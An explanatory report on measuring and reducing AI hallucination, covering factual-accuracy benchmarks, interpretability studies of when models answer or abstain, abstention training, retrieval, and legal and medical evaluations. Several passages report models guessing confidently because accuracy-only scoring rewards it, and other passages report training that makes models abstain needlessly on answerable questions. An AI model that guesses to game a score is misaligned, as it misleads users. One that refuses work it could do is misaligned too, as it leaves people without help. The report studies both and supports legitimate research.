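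In 2025, Google researchers found duplicate questions, wrong reference answers and an uneven mix of topics in SimpleQA. They cut it down to 1,000 questions, which they called SimpleQA Verified. Its main score, known as F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. If $c$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $a$ the share attempted, then

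$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

With the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 given earlier, this comes to 0.938 / 1.734, or 54%. An extra guess raises F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model at 54% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 27% chance of being right, while AA-Omniscience's net score rewards only guesses with more than a 50% chance. A developer who tuned a model for one of these tests would not get the best score on the other.

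Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score on SimpleQA Verified, 55.6%, when the test came out in September 2025. Two months later, Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Summaries and supplied documents

The software company Vectara tests a simpler skill, which is summarizing an article using only the information in it. Vectara uses its own classifier to check whether each model's summaries are consistent with the articles. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the classifier marks as inconsistent.

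Early versions of the test used about 1,000 short articles, and the best models had hallucination rates of only 1% or 2%. In November 2025, Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles, some of them much longer, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and the rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had one of the lowest, at 3.3%, while several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded 10%. As with AA-Omniscience, changing the test material changed the scores of the same models.

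A model could do well on Vectara's test by copying out a few safe sentences. Google's FACTS Grounding test guards against this. Each of its 1,719 tasks contains a document of up to about 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Judge models first disqualify any response that does not adequately address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. The original version used judges from three different developers, because a model may favour responses written in its own style.

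In December 2025, Google combined an updated version of its FACTS Grounding benchmark with tests of memory, search and image understanding. Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of 68.8%, and it scored 69% on the part that tests answers based on a supplied document. Models can give unfaithful answers even when they are supplied with the facts, but the other 31% is not a hallucination rate, because it includes responses that the judges rejected as inadequate.

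### Conversations and everyday prompts

Most benchmarks test models on single questions, but in a conversation a model's early mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. *HalluHard* (2026), a multi-turn test by Dongyang Fan and colleagues, starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and adds follow-up questions to each. Models must cite sources for their factual claims, and the grading system looks up each source to check that it exists and supports the claim. The best combination the team tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Often the source existed but did not support what the model had written. This error is harder for a reader to catch than an invented reference, because a quick search will find the source.

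Developers can measure something closer to ordinary use. For the GPT-5 system card, the safety document that accompanied the model in August 2025, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them. OpenAI reported two rates for each model:

| Model | Claims with an error, share of all factual claims | Responses with at least one major error, share of all responses |
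|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The first column includes both minor and major errors, and the second includes only major errors. A long response contains many claims, so even a small error rate per claim can mean that a large share of responses contain an error. If a response makes 20 claims and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

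These rates are far below those on AA-Omniscience, as expected when people ask easier questions and the model can search. They are more relevant to a typical user. But outsiders cannot repeat the test because the prompts are private. OpenAI also chose both the prompts and the grader for a test of its own product.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning helps only a little on closed-book tests. Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 rises from 77% at high effort to 79% at maximum effort, and its net score rises from 64 to 67. GPT-6 Astra's net score on the first version of the test was 44 at high effort and 43 at the two settings above it. Reasoning can help a model rule out wrong answers or recall a fact through related ones, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

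More reasoning can also make a model less likely to hold back when it is unsure. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, possibly because a model that reasons for longer finds a candidate answer more often and then gives it. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in April 2025. On PersonQA, its set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, both correct and incorrect. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

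In Vectara's summaries, reasoning models tended to do worse than simpler ones, which Vectara suggested was because they add their own inferences instead of staying with the article. But on OpenAI's everyday prompts, GPT-5 with extended reasoning made major errors in fewer than half as many responses as GPT-5 without it. The models in that test could search, so extra reasoning gave them a chance to look things up and compare sources. The results suggest that longer reasoning helps most when the model can get new evidence, and least when the task is to recall a fact or repeat a text faithfully.

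### Hard questions, fallible graders and unequal errors

The AA-Omniscience questions are ones the team believes only an expert could answer, and version 1.1 dropped those that most models had mastered, so Fable 5.2's 12% error rate should not be taken as its error rate in daily use. Removing easy questions helps the test distinguish between models, but it also keeps the error rate up as models improve. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources are American or British, so error rates may differ for other languages and countries.

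Graders also make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose their first grading model because it agreed with human markers better than the three alternatives they tried, but they don't report how often it disagreed with them. Their instructions to the grader are not fully consistent. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", while in another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. They also count "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is version "1.5.0" of a program, though few users would call that a hallucination.

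Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader for this test and two others in August 2026, and also updated a fourth test. Most models' scores on its main index moved by less than a point, although one rose by 2.7. That is reassuring about rankings, but many marks on individual answers can change without moving the average much. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had people check the claims that its grader had judged, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%.

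Contamination can also inflate scores. If a model's training text includes the test questions and their answers, the model can score well through memorization. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private for this reason. For version 1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with almost no difference on average. The public questions were therefore representative when that version came out, but they could still become contaminated if developers include them in later training data. SimpleQA's questions have been public since 2024, so high scores on it are harder to trust.

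None of these rates measures harm. AA-Omniscience gives the same penalty for a wrong version number in a programming library as for a wrong fact about anatomy, even though a programmer would probably discover the first mistake within minutes. Some newer tests are designed to account for the importance of an error. In one that Artificial Analysis runs on legal work, a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

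## Experiments on what causes false output and what reduces it

When a model gives a false answer, it may have had no internal signal that it lacked the knowledge, or it may have answered despite such a signal. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases, so researchers change the numbers inside a model as it runs and observe whether it answers or abstains. Other experiments test remedies by changing the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the training or the documents a model receives.

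### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Each layer of a model turns text into a long list of numbers called activations. Features are patterns in those numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

Researchers had the model continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it produced "pickleball". When they asked it the question as a chat assistant, it replied that it had no record of a sports figure by that name. By tracing the model's computation, they found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format alone switches on, so abstention appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress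 the group, and the model answers "basketball".

When the researchers then boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed them in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not stop it from answering about Jordan, and most effects required changes far larger than the features' normal activity, so the tracing has probably found only part of the mechanism.

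They also asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous one that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any suppression, it had declined to answer about a less famous researcher. The features seem to track whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has the particular fact. This could help explain why models invent references for real authors, though the evidence comes from very few examples. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), an earlier study, had also altered similar patterns in a chat model, making it invent answers about unknown names and refuse questions about known ones.

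### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that tip it towards answering or abstaining. They measured this preference just before the first token of the reply:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $z$ is a token's score before the model converts it to a probability. The first term is the highest score among tokens that begin an answer, and the second is the highest among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive $\Delta$ favours answering. Its sign matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

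The team tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Some questions were unanswerable because they had no settled answer or came with documents that lacked a necessary fact. When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the answerable one had the higher $\Delta$ about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contained information about which questions they could answer. Yet $\Delta$ still favoured answering on 11% to 41% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

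To find the parts responsible, the team gave each component an adjustable setting and tuned the settings to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They did this once while pushing all the settings up and once while pushing them down. The components whose settings resisted the push form the "circuit", typically about 5% of the model. Within it, the components that promote answering are usually in earlier layers than those that promote abstention.

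With the abstention-promoting components moderately amplified, the models answered 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but also needlessly abstained on about 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%. Amplifying the answer-promoting components had the opposite effects and, at extreme settings, nearly eliminated needless abstention. But even amplifying the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold left many unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain comes late and is often too weak to override the tendency to answer.

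Removing the answer-promoting components also turned many abstentions into answers, which complicates this account, and it made $\Delta$ much worse at separating the two kinds of question. These components evidently help to distinguish answerable questions as well as pushing the model to answer. The default also differs from Haiku's, which was to abstain unless known-answer features suppressed abstention. The studies used different models, questions and methods, so it is hard to tell whether their accounts conflict.

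The team also trained a small network to decide from the circuit's activations whether the model should answer or abstain. Correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. The published averages imply that unsupported answers fell much less, from about 30% to 25% of unanswerable questions. Most of the gain came from answering questions that the model would otherwise have declined.

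Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, changed how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, abstained from answering by editing its activations. They took the difference between its average activations on answerable questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and on paired unanswerable ones, such as who wrote a nonexistent novel. Adding this difference to the middle layers made the model abstain more, including on questions it could answer, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Directions computed from harmful requests also affected abstention on unknown facts. Safety training that changes how often a model refuses could therefore change how often it admits ignorance.

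Claims about single neurons need more caution. *H-Neurons* (2025) proposed that a small set of neurons predicts hallucination. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) notes that the set makes up fewer than 0.1% of all neurons and that scaling their activity changed hallucination rates. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-tested the claim on two small models and confirmed that such neurons predict errors. But in one of the models, 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked other parts of the model, so a different set might have predicted errors about as well. The neurons may be useful as a warning signal even if hallucination doesn't originate in them.

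### Stating the penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues tested their argument about scoring on four frontier models, using all the SimpleQA questions. For each question, they had a model produce two independent answers, then asked the same model whether they were consistent. If so, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table gives approximate shares of all questions when the prompt did not mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

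| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but accuracy fell for every model. GPT-5's score, for example, dropped from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the check.

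The team then included the scoring rule in each question, a format they call an open rubric. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the check raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30. The check also helps when graders apply the same penalty without telling the model, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The penalty itself makes the check worthwhile. Stating the rule also helps without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without requiring a second answer.

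The scores also rose by one or two points when the stated penalty was zero. In that condition, however, the second step chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so it tested a different technique.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, where answering improves the expected score only above 75% and 90% confidence, respectively. They would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. They were overconfident even when the prompt stated the stakes.

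In a separate run, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions when the prompt did not mention scoring, but on only 1.5% when the prompt said there was no penalty for errors. Correct answers rose from 16% to 22% of all questions and wrong answers rose from 21% to 77%, so only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right.

The experiment shows which scoring rules favour a more cautious system, but it did not test whether developers respond to those rules. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

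### Comparing several answers

The two-answer check is a cheap version of an older idea. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement between answers by their meaning, so that different wordings of the same fact count as agreement. In its simplest form, the method takes several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

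$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If ten answers all give the same birthday, $H$ is 0. If they give ten different dates, $H$ is about 2.3, a strong sign that the model is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which they describe as only a subset of hallucinations.

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's sampled answers, and an error repeated in every sample produces none. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples were all the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy ranked a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one 82% to 92% of the time when errors varied between samples, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent. The results could fall below the 50% expected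 by chance because self-consistent errors have an entropy of zero, while some right answers vary a little.

In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models (up to 72 billion parameters) made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training text may cause the self-consistent errors, but did not test this.

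Agreement checks also use a lot of computing. Tan and colleagues generated 16 answers per question, and comparing their meanings takes more computing. The Nature experiment needed only two answers and a comparison. Its larger drawback was that GPT-5 abstained on about 44% of questions, up from about 7%, and about a quarter of the answers that passed the check were still wrong.

### A second model as checker

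A different model may not repeat the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer across repeated samples, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build an error detector. They gave a second model the first model's answer, then trained a small classifier on both models' activations.

A classifier using only Qwen2.5-7B's activations ranked the model's self-consistent errors on science questions as more suspect than its right answers 82.5% of the time. Adding activations from a 3-billion-weight model of another family raised this to 84.5%, and adding those from Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 87.9%. Llama 3.1 70B needs roughly ten times as much computing as Qwen2.5-7B to read an answer. The classifier also needs labelled examples and access to both models' activations, which outside users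 of commercial models don't have.

Comparing the models' written answers doesn't require access to their internals, but it may work less well. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, agreement between models correctly ranked answerable and unanswerable questions about 67% of the time, compared with 53% for semantic entropy and 86% for their own detector. Several models can all answer a question that has no answer. Asking one model to criticise its own work is in principle weaker still, because the criticism depends on the same fallible judgement, a point *SoK* makes about retrieval. In mathematics, a proof assistant can replace the checking model, but there is no equivalent for ordinary factual claims.

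### Training models to abstain

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed the rewards in reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1. The training method generates a group of responses to each question and compares each reward $r$ with the rest of its group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A$ more likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If the reward only separates correct answers from everything else, both earn a reward of −1, so the model learns nothing. With separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, the abstention gets an $A$ of 1 and the wrong answer gets −1. If the group instead contains a correct answer and an abstention, the abstention gets an $A$ of −1. Training therefore pushes the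 model to abstain on questions where its attempts fail and to answer where some succeed.

The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, as shares of all questions.

| Training | Documents supplied | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No further training | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two rewards | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
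| Two rewards | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three rewards | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Three rewards | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training with two rewards almost eliminated abstention, which directly supports the claim that rewarding accuracy alone teaches a model to guess. With three rewards, wrong answers fell by more than half, but so did some of the correct ones. The drop was clearest when documents were supplied, where the model trained with three rewards answered 44% of questions correctly, compared with 52% for the model trained with two. Once training is finished, abstention needs no extra samples, so it takes much less compute than an agreement check. However, confident errors still made up almost a fifth of all responses.

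This kind of training can also fail. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards can cause a model to abstain too much early in training and never recover. The formula suggests that this happens because, when every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and nothing indicates that an answer would have earned more. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses such collapses mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

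*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same reward for abstaining on two small models. On multiple-choice medical questions, the reward cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model abstained on 41% of them. A 2-billion-parameter Granite model ended up abstaining on every question. On open-ended questions, the method did not reduce errors because the models abstained too rarely at the start for training to reinforce abstaining.

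*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a variable reward for models that search the web. The method estimates the model's chance $p$ of answering each training question correctly, then sets a basic reward of $1 - p$ for abstaining. Answering earns $p$ on average, so it earns more than abstaining only if $p$ is above one half. A further adjustment counters drift towards abstaining too often or too rarely.

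### Supplying documents

Retrieval mostly increases the number of right answers, and its effect on wrong ones varies. When the original Llama model in the table was given documents, its share of correct answers rose by 5.6 percentage points, but it also abstained less often, so its errors did not fall. Wei and colleagues found a much larger benefit for Qwen2.5-7B, whose correct answers rose from 22.7% to 38.6% while wrong ones fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. Retrieval and abstention training work well together. Once Llama had been trained with three rewards, adding documents raised its correct answers from 31.0% to 44.4% and slightly reduced its errors.

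The retrieved documents may still lack the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that was asked how much a company raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The documents covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The system replied that the company had raised nothing, treating the missing information as evidence that no fundraising took place.

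Instructing a model to use only the documents prevents some errors of this kind but can also keep it from using correct knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a system that answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects correctly from memory. It scored about six points lower with retrieved documents. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers from memory when asked which team Kaepernick played for, but reported that it had too little information to answer when the search had missed the answer. It abstained in all 147 runs where the passages were true but irrelevant. The prompts for the two conditions had to differ, so the six-point gap is not an exact measure of retrieval's effect.

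Retrieval also requires a search and a longer input for every question. Letting the model answer from memory when the documents lack the answer can reduce the loss of coverage, but it brings back the risk of invented facts.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Some of these findings do not depend on a model's size. An agreement check will pass any error that the model always repeats, and a reward that treats abstention as failure will favour guessing in any model. How large the effects are is much less likely to carry over from one model to another. Even among the four frontier models in the Nature experiment, the same check cut wrong answers by about two thirds in three but by only a third in Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on about a third of the questions.

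The interpretability results have some support beyond the smallest models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their method on models with 27 and 35 billion weights, where it improved the choice between answering and abstaining by an average of 6.3 percentage points on new question sets. These models are still far from frontier systems, whose developers seldom give outsiders access to activations. The Haiku study suggests that commercial models also contain signals about what they can answer, but it does not suggest that the same circuit controls them.

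A frontier model gives more correct answers before abstention training, so it may be less likely than a 2-billion-weight model to end up abstaining on every question. It also has more correct answers to lose if training makes it too cautious. Retrieval should help a frontier model less with common facts, most of which it already knows, than with recent or obscure ones. Retrieval does not eliminate errors in frontier models either, as the HalluHard result for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search shows.

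## Tests and trials in medicine and law

Researchers evaluate AI for professional work in two ways. In a test, they give the tool a question or a set of documents and grade its answer. In a trial, people use the tool and researchers grade their decisions. The results can differ a lot, because a doctor or lawyer may catch the tool's error, miss it, or reject correct advice. Most evaluations in law are tests, while medicine has both tests and trials.

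### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal research looks well suited to retrieval because courts publish their opinions and a lawyer can look up any citation. By 2023, judges had begun to sanction lawyers for citing cases a chatbot had made up, and companies were promising to fix the problem. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations.

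*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported a Stanford-led test of these claims. The team preregistered the test, publishing its plan before collecting results. It wrote 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 on law that varies by place or had recently changed, 30 on simple facts about cases, and 22 with a false premise. For example, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was in the majority in *Obergefell*, the 2015 decision that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States, but one false-premise question asked why she dissented.

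The graders counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer's claims. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and properly supported. Refusals, and correct answers without a supporting citation, counted as incomplete. The table gives shares of all questions.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
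| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | just over 60% | 17% |
| GPT-4, without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but for two of them this was largely because they gave fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, about 21% of those from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with 44% to 47% for the other two legal tools and GPT-4.

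A quick check would miss some of the errors. In one answer, Lexis+ AI treated the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The case that set out the test is real, so a lawyer who only confirmed that it exists would find nothing wrong. Legal retrieval has to find text that is on topic, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and is still in force. A search by similarity of wording guarantees at most the first of these.

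The team chose many of the questions because it expected them to be difficult, so the range of 17% to 33% is not an estimate of the rate in a lawyer's everyday work. The study tested products from 2024, and their makers have since changed the underlying models, so the percentages shouldn't be quoted as current.

### Whole legal assignments

Newer tests give AI agents complete assignments. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe its tasks in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* as modelled on how large law firms assign and review work. The agent receives a short instruction and a client's files, and must produce a document for review.

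LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one example, the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent has to read eight major contracts and other papers, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. Harvey planted nine legal issues in the files and wrote 57 criteria for grading the memo. The agent passes only if the memo meets all 57.

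This rule produces a very large gap between the share of criteria a model meets and the share of tasks it passes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria but passed only 16.9% of 1,235 tasks. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 passed 13.3% when Harvey ran it on tasks that Harvey keeps private.

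The gap is mostly arithmetic. The median task has 56 criteria, so a model that meets 92% of them leaves four or five unmet. If each criterion were an independent 92% chance, the model would meet all 56 only

$$0.92^{56} \approx 0.9\%$$

of the time. Mythos 5 did much better than that because its failures cluster in some tasks and leave others clean. Under the same assumption, a model would need to meet about 98.8% of the criteria to pass half of its tasks.

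Two other organisations have run LAB on 120 private tasks. Their methods differ from each other's and from Anthropic's, so the rows below show the size of the gap but not how the models rank.

| Run | System | Criteria met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 92.0% | 16.9% |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
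| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |

The July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Fable 5 led the 28 models in that test, and 13 of them passed no task. Argon had the best result in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). That test has only 120 tasks, so Argon's pass rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, and its lead over the two systems at 25% could easily be luck.

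Agents often fail a criterion because they left something out, such as a clause they overlooked, so a failed criterion is weak evidence of hallucination. A more serious problem is that a memo can meet every criterion and still include something the agent made up, because a rubric mostly lists what a document should contain. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore checks each document against the client's files and gives it no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

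The check separates systems with similar rubric results. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, slightly more than OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. Astra for Law, the best system on this test, averaged 0.03, or about four across all 120 tasks. Hallucinations can therefore account for only about three of the 79 points it lost, and its main weakness is incomplete or mistaken analysis. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the closed-book test of general knowledge, averaged 0.75 material hallucinations per task and scored 7.2%, so broad factual knowledge evidently does not keep a model faithful to a client's papers.

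All-or-nothing grading may understate how useful a draft is, since a lawyer could start from one that meets 94% of the criteria. But the lawyer wouldn't know which three or four points were missing, and finding them would mean going back through the contracts, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save. Neither organisation lists a score for human lawyers on the same tasks, and AI models do the grading, so the pass rates are better for comparing systems than for judging how far any system is from a competent associate.

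### False details and harmful omissions in medical tests

In medicine, a language model can pick up a false statement from the question it is given. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. They tested six models, which accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it at rates ranging from 50% to 82%. When the prompt told the models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty, the average rate fell from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%.

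These percentages measure how often the models accepted a planted error, not how often a model invents something when the notes are correct, which should be much rarer. The weakness still matters in practice because a patient's record can contain a mistyped test name or an old diagnosis that another doctor has since ruled out. The models tested are also old by now.

Other tests measure harm instead of falsehood. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions released one such benchmark, NOHARM, in December 2025. It uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists listed 4,249 possible actions in response to these questions, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug, and rated how much each would help or harm the patient. When the researchers asked 31 models for recommendations, the worst models gave advice that could cause severe harm in up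 to 22% of cases.

About 77% of the errors in NOHARM were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend something the patient needed. Such an answer may contain no false statements, so a hallucination rate would miss most of the harm that NOHARM found. This also complicates the case for abstention, because a model that says less will make fewer false claims but may leave out an urgent referral. The best models scored about ten percentage points higher than generalist physicians on the benchmark's safety score. Scores on ordinary benchmarks of medicine and general ability predicted safety only moderately well, with correlations of just over 0.6.

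### The public with a chatbot

A patient who asks a chatbot for help has to describe their case and interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the University of Oxford calls it the largest user study of its kind.

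Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone's symptoms and circumstances. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as an internet search.

When given the scenarios directly, the three models on average named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition more often, in 47% of cases, and did no worse at choosing an action.

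In the transcripts, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or slightly more, well below 95%. Often the user had left out an important symptom. Many users then failed to pick the right suggestion from the several they received, which lowered the success rate to about a third. Small differences in wording could also change the reply. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to go to an emergency department and the other to lie down in a dark room.

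Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the simulated results did not predict which conversations would go wrong. Developers who test medical chatbots on simulated users may therefore overestimate how well the chatbots work with real people.

The models date from 2024. Newer ones ask more follow-up questions and may draw out the missing symptoms, which would recover part of the loss. This needs testing, and a higher score on a medical exam would not settle it, since GPT-4o already did well on such exams. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone who is really ill may describe symptoms more fully or less calmly.

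### Physicians and wrong advice

Access to GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' diagnostic reasoning in an early trial, though physicians should be better than the public at judging a chatbot's suggestions. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

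The opposite failure is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured it in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice was correct on every case. The researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's advice on three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

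The physicians who received correct advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice included errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. The errors appeared in half the cases, so if the other half were unaffected, scores on the cases with errors fell by about 23 points. The physicians knew that AI makes mistakes, and they were free to ignore the advice.

Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and doesn't show whether doctors do better with AI or without it. An error in half of all cases is also far more than a current model would make on ordinary cases, which could skew the results in either direction. Participants who saw so many errors had more chances to become suspicious, while a doctor whose tool is right 98 times in a row has good reason to stop checking and may then miss the next error.

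A warning attached to each answer seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), researchers randomized 72 physicians with AI training, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Its advice again contained planted serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red reliability rating produced by three language models from different families. The physicians with the warnings scored significantly higher, but they saw both kinds together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

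### Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics

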